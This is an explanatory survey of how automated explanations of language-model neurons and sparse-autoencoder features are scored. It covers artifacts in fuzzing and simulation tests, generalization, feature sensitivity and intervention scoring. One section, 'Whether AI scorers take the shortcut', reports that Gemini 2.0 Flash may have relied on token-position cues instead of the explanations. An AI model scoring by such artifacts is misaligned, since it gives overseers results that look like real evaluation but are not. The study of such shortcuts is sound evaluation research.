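Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a scorer could do knowing only how the test was put together, and nothing about the explanation or the text. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of learned features and their scores. Chen took 500 random features from GPT-2 small, for which the site had stored 1,001 fuzzing runs by AI scorers.

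A run typically has 20 passages in which the feature fires and five in which it does not. The giveaway is in the way the software chooses how many tokens to mark for the scorer. In an activating passage, it marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In a non-activating passage there is nothing to measure, so it marks n random tokens. To set n, it counts all the active tokens in the activating passages, including the weak ones, takes the average and rounds up. A made-up feature shows the effect:

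| Passage | Activations above zero | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activating | 10, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Activating | 8, 4 | 2 |
| Activating | 6, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Non-activating | none | 3 |

The three activating passages have 3, 2 and 3 active tokens. The average is 2.67, which rounds to an n of 3, so every non-activating passage gets three marks. The activating passages get fewer because their weak activations count towards n but are not marked. In the real runs, non-activating passages had an average of 3.6 marks and activating passages had 1.9.

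The rule "answer yes unless there are exactly n marks" is therefore right about every non-activating passage. It fails only on the roughly 6% of activating passages that also have exactly n marks. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.94) / 2, or 0.97. Chen reports 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the AI scorers that read the explanations.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule uses n, which the AI scorers do not have. Chen therefore also tried rules that do not use n. One answers yes whenever a passage has fewer marks than the largest number in its run. On 500 new features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the AI scorers. On only 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n easily beat the AI scorers, but the result without n was unclear. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the published code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order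 of the passages in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked, which makes a serious mistake unlikely.

The problem also occurs in Delphi, EleutherAI's current library. Chen rebuilt its passage sampler and found that it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage. A rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. Detection avoids this problem because it shows passages without marks.

A simulator can also score well without using the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token 91% of the time. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

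A different weakness of OpenAI's mix of top and random passages is that a simulator can raise its score by identifying the active passages, even if it can't identify the active words. Suppose a neuron's activations are (0, 8) in one two-token passage and (0, 0) in another. A simulator that identifies only the active passage might predict (4, 4) and (0, 0), which gives a correlation of 0.58 over all four tokens. In a sample of 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen found that predicting 1 throughout the five most active passages and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 with the explanation. OpenAI's files list those five passages first, so a rule can find them from the order alone. GPT-4 did not see that order, so it could not have used such a rule. An explanation can legitimately help to identify the active passages, but the total score doesn't show how much came from that and how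 much from finding the right words.

### Whether AI scorers take the shortcut

A language model that can see the marks may still not count them. Chen tested this by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length, so that the number and position of marks no longer revealed which passages were activating. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main scorers on Neuronpedia, changed by only 0.001, so it did not depend on the number or position of marks.

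The evidence on the other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is less reassuring. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, which may mean that it was using the position as a cue. Llama's acceptance rate dropped by less than four points, which suggests that those passages were not simply harder. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not test it on the corrected passages.

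When Paulo and colleagues assigned explanations to the wrong features, fuzzing scores fell to about chance. A scorer that relied mainly on the marks would have kept a high score. This check could miss a scorer that uses the marks only in doubtful cases, because such a scorer may answer no to every example when the explanation is obviously wrong.

Chen also built a cleaner simulation test for 49 of the GPT-2 features, using ordinary web text cut at random positions so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real explanation did better than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within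 a passage. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, as the scorer, the average correlation was 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

So the explanations contain real information about when the features fire, but not a great deal. A correlation of 0.331 means the predictions account for about 11% of the variance in the activations. Jev scored 0.478 with the same explanations on Neuronpedia's own passages. Much of the difference seems to come from passage length. In a separate experiment, 17-token passages scored 0.084 higher than 64-token ones, while centring the peak made almost no difference. A score of 0.4 therefore means little without a description of the kind of passages the scorer saw.

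The ranking of features by score may be more reliable than the scores themselves. Features that scored well on Neuronpedia's passages also tended to score well on the cleaner ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A test that Chen specified in advance found no evidence that the position of the peak was distorting the ranking. But the same test also detected nothing in 200 attempts when Chen deliberately added a position cue to some of the features. The cue raised the scores without changing the order much, so it is still unknown whether the test would detect a real distortion of the ranking.

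Chen could rescore only one published comparison, between two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. Paulo and colleagues had found a slightly higher median score for the larger dictionary, 0.76 against 0.73. When Llama did the scoring, removing the giveaway marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama did not reproduce the published order with either set of marks, and its own gap was too uncertain to show which autoencoder is better. The rescoring therefore neither confirms nor refutes the published rankings.

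### The controls a score needs

Most of the remedies are cheap compared with writing the explanations:

- Run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and, for learned features, on an autoencoder with random parts. The difference between the two scores is the evidence of learning. A measure such as entropy should accompany it, so that a list of word detectors doesn't pass for something deeper.
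- Score shuffled explanations and simple rules on exactly the same passages. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if the real explanation beats the best rule and the shuffled one does not.
- Cut passages at random positions, and mark the non-activating ones in the same way as the activating ones. For simulation, report separately how well the scorer finds the right tokens within a passage.
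- Repeat the test on several draws of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the overlap of the top features is less than twice chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of passages and draws, and the explainer.

All of these controls are needed, because each misses faults that another would catch. Rewording the explanation doesn't change the counting rule's answers, so the rule would look stable in a test with paraphrases. The explanation "the word *papers*" would beat both a shuffled explanation and a counting rule, even though it comes from an untrained network. Goodfire's 95% comes from a detection test, so the marks cannot have inflated it. Running the same agents on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of that score comes from neurons that respond to a single word.

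## Does an explanation hold on text it was not drawn from?

Most scores are computed on text from the same collection as the explanation, so even a score that passes all these controls may not hold on other text. Early evidence of this problem came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the vector of 768 numbers that the model's last layer produces for a sentence. They call each position in this vector a neuron, although it is an output dimension, not the kind of MLP neuron described above.

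"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" compared the sentences that activated each of the model's neurons most across four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. An explainer given only one of these lists would probably have written a confident description, and a test on more text from the same collection could well have confirmed it.

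Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators agreed that 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists had a pattern, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in a given direction within a region therefore tend to be close to one another and have something in common. The sentences furthest in the same direction in another collection may have something different in common.

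Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The team split each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. This held for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, it would hold for 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four. So BERT did have general patterns, but far fewer than appeared in any one collection.

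These results are about whole sentences in an old model, so they don't carry over directly to the units of current models. But learned features still depend on the text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the features' scores vary widely between corpora, and that some features don't fire at all in a given corpus. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with only 1% in the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data.

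### What the strongest examples leave out

Cunningham and colleagues usually scored their explanations on OpenAI's mix of top and random passages. The scores were much lower on random passages alone, as OpenAI had also found.

Cunningham and colleagues expected a small random sample to underestimate the true correlation because it rarely contains a strong activation. Low scores on random samples may therefore not mean that explanations written from the strongest passages fit only the strongest activations. The learned features still scored higher than other kinds of direction on random samples, so choosing the top passages does not fully explain their high scores.

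In one dimension of the residual stream, a large share of the strongest activations fall on apostrophes, but very few of the middle and lower activations do. An explainer shown only the strongest activations would label the dimension "apostrophes" and miss most of what it responds to.

Showing the explainer weaker examples too, as EleutherAI does, doesn't fully solve the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on examples from all ten bands of activation strength can become too broad to mean much. One would expect this if a unit's weaker responses differ from its stronger ones and the explainer has to cover them all in one phrase.

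For their post *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features from Gemma 2 2B by hand. They judged that 19 failed, seven of them because the explanation did not match the range of text on which the feature fires. They also report that activations below the top range, which make up more than 98% of the total, look much noisier than the top ones.

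They then asked interpretability researchers to write fuller explanations that took these activations into account. On 27 features, the researchers' explanations scored 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For example, one feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The researchers' explanation listed all three and scored 59%, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

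Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confuse the scorer. If so, the usual tests encourage explainers to leave out rare uses, and an agent that revises its explanation to raise the score will learn to do the same. But the sample is small, and the experts may have been wrong about some features.

How much an omission matters depends on whether the missing activations are weak or merely rare. Goodfire's results suggest that a neuron's weak activations have little effect on the model. But a neuron can also respond strongly to something rare, as the Colorado neuron does to tornadoes, and an explainer given only a few dozen passages will easily miss it.

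### Writing new text from a description

Another test, which Goodfire also used, is to have a model write new text from the description. If the unit does not activate on that text, the description is missing something. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this test both to train an explainer and to judge it.

Their explainer is a version of the model under study. The researchers add the learned feature's direction to the residual stream at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer describes the feature without seeing any example passages. It first learns the format from existing labels on Neuronpedia. For each new feature, it writes six candidate descriptions, and a second model writes four texts from each. A candidate's reward is the feature's strongest activation on any of its four texts. Training makes the explainer favour the highest-scoring candidate over one that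 sounds plausible but scores clearly lower. The researchers run two rounds of this process.

They evaluated the result on 300 unseen features in each of six layers. A model wrote ten sentences from each description, and a sentence counted as a success if it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on record at Neuronpedia. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
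|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The first three columns are Neuronpedia's labels, and GPT-4o mini wrote the default ones. On the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default comes from using a stronger explainer, and the special training adds a few points. Even the best descriptions fail for about half of the sentences, and for almost three-quarters in the middle of the largest model. Some of these failures are sentences where the feature fired, but too weakly to meet the demanding threshold.

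A reasonable label can fail on new text. Neuronpedia's default label for one Gemma feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about an HTML template, written from this label, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from that description produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

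GPT-5 explained a Llama feature as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report fits this explanation but did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer described it as film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing three invented titles of this kind produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum of 3.0.

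He and colleagues call the second label a hallucination. It seems more accurate to call it too broad, since "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". The label could fit every example GPT-5 saw and still be wrong about almost all other verbs. The new records also show that the strongest examples in a collection can be far weaker than the strongest possible ones.

This test's weakness is that it rewards narrow descriptions. Text written from the description "film titles that include *Hates*" produces strong activations, but the feature might also fire on an ordinary sentence about somebody who hates Mondays, and the test would never reveal it. In another example, training changed "references to naval ships and their specifications", which had a success rate of 0, into a description of Royal Navy shipbuilding and commissioning that includes "cancellation and fate information", which had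 a success rate of 1. The new description is more useful for writing text that makes the feature fire, but text about other ships may activate the feature too.

When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, the success rate rose, but the descriptions matched the features' effects on the model's output less well. They suggest that choosing candidates for maximum activation narrows their meaning. Their test is best combined with one that takes passages where the feature fires and counts how many the description covers.

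### When the unit misses cases

If a unit doesn't activate on text that fits its description, the description may be wrong. If the unit is a learned feature, it may also be unreliable itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two causes by testing features without descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

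Most features had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were similar to the original examples, the researchers showed people 62 that had failed to activate the feature. The raters found 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

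About 6% of the features that looked most interpretable miss at least half of the cases they seem to cover. The proportion could be different for the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled. Some were too rare, and others stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages.

One known cause is feature absorption. A dictionary may contain a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Because training penalizes active features, the mathematics feature can end up inactive whenever the algebra feature fires. The explanation "mathematics" then fits every passage that activates the feature, but wrongly implies that the feature also fires on algebra. Larger dictionaries have more specialized features, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. They did not test neurons, whose activations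 carry no such penalty.

Learned features for reasoning have held up much worse. Researchers often look for them by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and choosing the features whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, took candidates found this way and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted tokens were enough to activate 45–90% of the candidates.

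They then had a language model look for counterexamples to the remaining features they analysed. It found text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. It also reworded reasoning that normally activates the features so that it kept its meaning but no longer activated them. No feature passed all the tests.

Ma, Liang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Suppose that an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 in its own direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies from one text to the next. In a made-up case it also has a total strength of 1, but spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each has only 0.1:

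√(100 × 0.1²) = 1

The sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each entry and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue's entry falls from 1 to 0.7, and the reasoning entries, none of which is above 0.3, all become zero. The autoencoder then has a feature for "wait" that fires on most reasoning, and an explainer that reads the passages where it fires most strongly will naturally call it a reasoning feature.

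These tests are strict. A search for counterexamples finds the worst cases, so it doesn't show how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text. A combination of features could also represent the model's reasoning even if no single feature does. But a feature that responds to the word "wait" is still a poor way to tell whether a model is reasoning.

### Rare units and false alarms

Most units are silent on most text, so a description that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. Take an illustrative unit that fires on 1 passage in 1,000, with a description that errs 5% of the time on active passages and 5% of the time on silent ones. In 100,000 passages, the result would be:

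| | Description fits | Description doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unit silent | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The unit fires on only 95 of the 5,090 passages the description flags, or about 2%. The description would still score 0.95 on a detection test with equal numbers of active and silent passages. Goodfire's descriptions could have a similar problem despite scoring 95% on detection, depending on how the errors divide between active and silent passages.

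Many learned features are rarer than the unit in the example. Paulo and colleagues estimate that each feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages. For a feature active in 1 in 10,000 passages, the same error rates would mean that only about 0.2% of the flagged passages were flagged correctly.

The usual tests are too small to rule this out. In the first example, half of the flagged passages would be correct only if the description were wrong on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 silent passages. Even if a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 silent passages, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would make about 97% of the flagged passages false alarms.

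Whether an explanation holds on new text matters when someone uses the description in place of the unit, for example to infer from the label "deception" that the model was being deceptive when the unit fired, or to predict where the unit will fire next. Researchers don't need the description to find out whether a unit fires on a given passage, because they can run the model and check.

Larger tests would help, but most random passages are easy to reject. Code in a similar language is a better test of whether a feature responds to Dart than a recipe is. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore choose sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and find that this exposes biases in existing methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses similar passages,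 choosing ones that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the one under test. It takes the examples for explaining and for testing from separate articles, and its active test passages cover the whole range of activation strengths.

Near misses also reveal labels that don't distinguish a unit from its neighbours. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features. Of these, 101 had the label "plural nouns", and 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. An ordinary detection test doesn't penalize shared labels, because "plural nouns" can separate active passages from random ones for every feature in the group. But if the 101 features respond to different plural nouns, the label is too broad for each of them.

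### Several descriptions for one unit

A natural way to handle a unit with several uses is to write several descriptions of it. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sort them into five groups by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group. OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it cover quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

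To test a description, the team has a model write text that fits it, then calculates the probability that the unit is more active on this text than on ordinary text. Chance level is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions scores 0.85 on average, while OpenAI's single descriptions score 0.64.

But a method that writes five descriptions has five chances to get one right. The average over all five is 0.65, almost the same as OpenAI's. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons the descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The gap between that score and the 0.85 for the best of a neuron's own five descriptions is good evidence that at least one of them usually contains real information, but not that the other four do. Results are weaker elsewhere, with the best of five scoring only 0.54 for learned features in Gemma.

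Neither number measures whether the five descriptions together cover what the unit does. If 90% of a unit's activations are on dates and the rest are on tea, a set of descriptions that includes "dates" but not "tea" can still get full marks for its best description. A better test would count a passage as a predicted activation if any of the five descriptions fits it, then check for both misses and false alarms.

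PRISM also has the problem of relying on top examples, since it uses only the top 1% of activations. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions based on such examples depend on the corpus and can miss patterns that are rare in it or absent from it.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Most of the studies that Feldhus and Kopf list in their survey took their examples from general web text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, published in November 2026, testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and argues that a theory proves its worth by predicting what happens in new situations. The post suggests five kinds of text that would be a hard test:

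- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process whose state is hidden
- nonsense made of random words or phrases
- unusual tokens and sequences that make models behave strangely, such as "solidgoldmagikarp"
- system prompts, and documents that developers emphasize in training to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

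The post questions Goodfire's results but doesn't run these tests, so it doesn't show that the results fail. A model wrote new passages from Goodfire's descriptions, but they covered only the kinds of text the descriptions mention. The harder test is to choose the text first and then see whether the descriptions predict which neurons fire. At a minimum, testingthewaters suggests, an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

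Researchers have done something similar by hand for a single feature. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a feature that seems to fire when the text is about to repeat a phrase that ended in "board". On repeated random text, it fired only where the repeated word was "board". It did not fire when "board" was the obvious next word for another reason, as after "ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it did once the researchers added an earlier occurrence of the phrase.

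The feature also did not activate in some cases that fit the description. In these cases, "board" was clearly not the right next word, often because the text was repeating something else more strongly. The description therefore held on unfamiliar text but needed an exception, which the researchers found only by looking for failures.

Testing an explanation on nonsense measures something different from testing it on new subjects. A unit that rarely fires won't fire on most nonsense, so its failure to fire is weak evidence that its description is right. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on images, warns against assuming that a feature will detect its concept reliably because it doesn't fire on artificial inputs. It also points out that autoencoders learn only to rebuild their training data, which doesn't guarantee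 how their features behave on other data.

Jailbreaks may be the hardest of the five, because the people who write them search for inputs that make the model depart from its usual behaviour. A random sample of web text is unlikely to contain many of those inputs, and an explanation generated without them will probably omit how a unit responds to them.

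## Does an explanation say what the unit does to the output?

A description can predict a unit's activations on every kind of text and still leave out what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI's full-stop neuron fires on full stops whether its function is to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. Anyone who wants to switch a unit off or turn it up needs to know both what activates it and how it affects the output.

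The weights keep trigger and effect apart. Once a neuron's reading weights have set its activation a, its effect on the stream x depends only on a and the neuron's fixed output vector w:

x → x + a·w

If a neuron's output weights, w, are (0.5, −1), an activation of 4 adds (2, −4) and an activation of −4 adds (−2, 4). Shone and Dunlap therefore think of a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The text determines the size and sign of what the neuron adds, but the result always lies along the same line. The architecture doesn't require w to resemble the reading weights, so knowing what activates a neuron doesn't necessarily show how it affects the output.

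Some tests measure the output but don't check whether the description covers the unit's effect on it. In OpenAI's ablation score and the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues, predicted activations replace the real ones, but the model still multiplies them by the real w, so a description that names only the trigger can get a perfect score. Recovering 73% of the damage means that the descriptions predict the firings that matter to the output, but a reader may still be unable to work out from a description what those firings do.

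### High scores and weak effects

In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons correctly describe what activates each neuron and what effect it has. In the first test, they read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on every string that fits the explanation and on nothing else. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, and the researchers put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activates each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits the explanation.

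On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations (precision), and only 50% of the strings that made them fire fit those explanations (recall). A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia.

These explanations could score above 0.8 because OpenAI computed each score on only ten excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score will suffer only if "2001" turns up in the test. If a fraction n of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

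1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

With "2001" in one excerpt in 1,000, the test would catch the mistake about 0.5% of the time.

The recall of 50% may be a little too low, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, and Goodfire's later results suggest that weak activations have little effect on the model. But the same rule makes the precision of 64% too high, since even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

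The second test copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

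Since concepts may be spread over many neurons, Huang and colleagues swapped whole groups. They chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's explanations, and set tasks that depend on them, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped a growing share of them, starting from the top of each list:

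- by the score of an explanation that names the concept
- by how selectively the neuron fires on the relevant tokens in the test sentences
- at random

On most tasks, the neurons with the best explanations had no more effect on the output than random ones. Explanations about numbers did better than chance but far worse than ranking neurons by how selectively they fired. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

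They concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for understanding effects. The second ranking also used only information about when neurons fire, but that information was accurate. Since it succeeded, much of the failure probably also had a simpler cause, which is that the explanations were wrong about when neurons fire. The single-neuron test is also strict, because a neuron that supplies a tenth of the evidence for "2001" would fail it completely.

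Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear what they cover. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could fit both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers. Swapping activations in the first neuron should have quite different results from swapping them in the second.

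### Describing a unit by the words it promotes

An obvious fix is to show the explainer what a unit promotes in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learned feature that fires on text about bidding and competition and promotes the word "war" in various spellings and languages. The input description, "bidding and offers", and the output description, "war", are each incomplete, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "bidding war", "trade war" and "culture war".

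The researchers find the promoted words in two ways. Vocabulary projection treats the unit's output vector v as if it were the model's final stream and converts it into a score for every token:

token scores = W_U · norm(v)

One method applies the logit lens to a unit instead of an activation. A single matrix multiplication gives each token a score, and the explainer describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, token change, runs the model on 32 short random prompts with and without the unit held at a high value, then lists the tokens whose scores change most on average. Neither method needs to search millions of tokens for text that activates the unit.

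Each description then faced two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers held the unit at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think that". They did the same with two random units, and Gemini had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. These are the pass rates in per cent, with the input test first and the output test second:

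| Units | Strongest passages | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream features | 56.6, 49.2 | 50.1, 56.5 | 44.7, 54.9 | 66.6, 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP features | 50.4, 35.1 | 20.9, 37.2 | 22.3, 40.3 | 55.7, 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream features | 30.3, 71.8 | 18.2, 64.2 | 21.4, 72.0 | 36.0, 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6, 36.9 | 71.2, 45.8 | 74.0, 43.8 | 86.2, 41.8 |

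Descriptions are usually written from the passages that activate a unit most strongly. For neurons and MLP features, these descriptions are almost useless for predicting effects, passing the output test only 35–37% of the time, barely above chance. Adding the words a unit promotes helps most with Gemma's features, and for those in the residual stream it raises pass rates on both tests by 10 points or more. For Llama's residual stream features, it makes no difference to the output test. For neurons, vocabulary projection alone passes the output test 45.8% of the time, which is still low but better than the combination.

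The input pass rates for neurons and learned features aren't comparable. A learned feature that doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences fails the test, but a neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a meaningless description of a neuron would pass about half the time.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 of Gemma's features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "bidding" and "war", and for another 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader version of the trigger. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation. So even when a feature is easy to describe in both ways, a description of the trigger alone is often incomplete.

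Promoted words can also help find inputs that activate units that seem never to fire. The team took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia lists as dead and built about 1,600 prompts for each from its promoted and suppressed tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most successes came from a prompt with a single token after the start-of-text marker. Sentences written from the descriptions worked much less often. Because the team tried so many prompts per feature, the results are better evidence that the features can fire than that the descriptions are good.

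Both methods can describe only effects that show up as words. A unit that tracks position in a sentence may have no such effect. Vocabulary projection also works worse in early layers, where the residual stream differs most from that of the final layer.

A list of promoted words may itself mix several subjects. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate them using the weights alone. They measure how far a vector concentrates on a few tokens by its kurtosis:

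kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A vector that raises one token in 100 and leaves the rest alone has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that raises half of them equally has a kurtosis of 1. An algorithm starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors and rotates it to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens it has found and starts again, up to 50 times. The researchers call the result of each run a vocabulary channel.

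The researchers apply this method to a neuron's output vector and to the weights that read the residual stream. Removing one channel from a neuron's weights disabled the matching response or the promotion of the matching concept, and left others intact. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions that combine all the channels won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating text. The main experiments cover 100 neurons in each of only four layers, and the researchers chose layers where the weights line up well with the vocabulary.

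### Scoring an explanation by changing the unit

Paulo and colleagues found a learned feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. They call such units output features, and they have a good argument that these will matter more as models improve. To describe when a late unit fires, an explainer has to approximate everything the model has worked out up to that point. This gets harder as models become more capable, but the unit's effect may still be limited to a handful of words.

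Detection and fuzzing can't credit an explanation for getting the effect right, so Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring. They take passages that activate the feature and cut each one at the first token where it does. The model then writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A scorer reads each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an unusual amount of something, and they record the probability p that it would fill the gap with the explanation z:

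S = average of log p(z | text with the feature turned up) − average of log p(z | normal text)

If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.1% after the normal text, the difference in log probability is ln(0.02 / 0.001), or about 3.0. An explanation that fits both texts equally well scores 0, even if it describes the passage accurately.

Researchers need to control how strongly they change a feature. If they turn it up far enough, the model may write one word over and over, and almost any feature becomes easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust each intervention until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

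Real features with their own explanations had clearly higher intervention scores than features from a random autoencoder, and higher scores than real features with shuffled explanations. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so features that seem hard to explain from their inputs were, if anything, a little easier to explain by their effects. Some low scores in earlier studies may therefore come from looking at a unit's inputs instead of its effects.

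Scores were small in early layers and rose towards the output. The small scores may understate what early features do, because their effects pass through many layers before they reach the text and may not appear within eight tokens.

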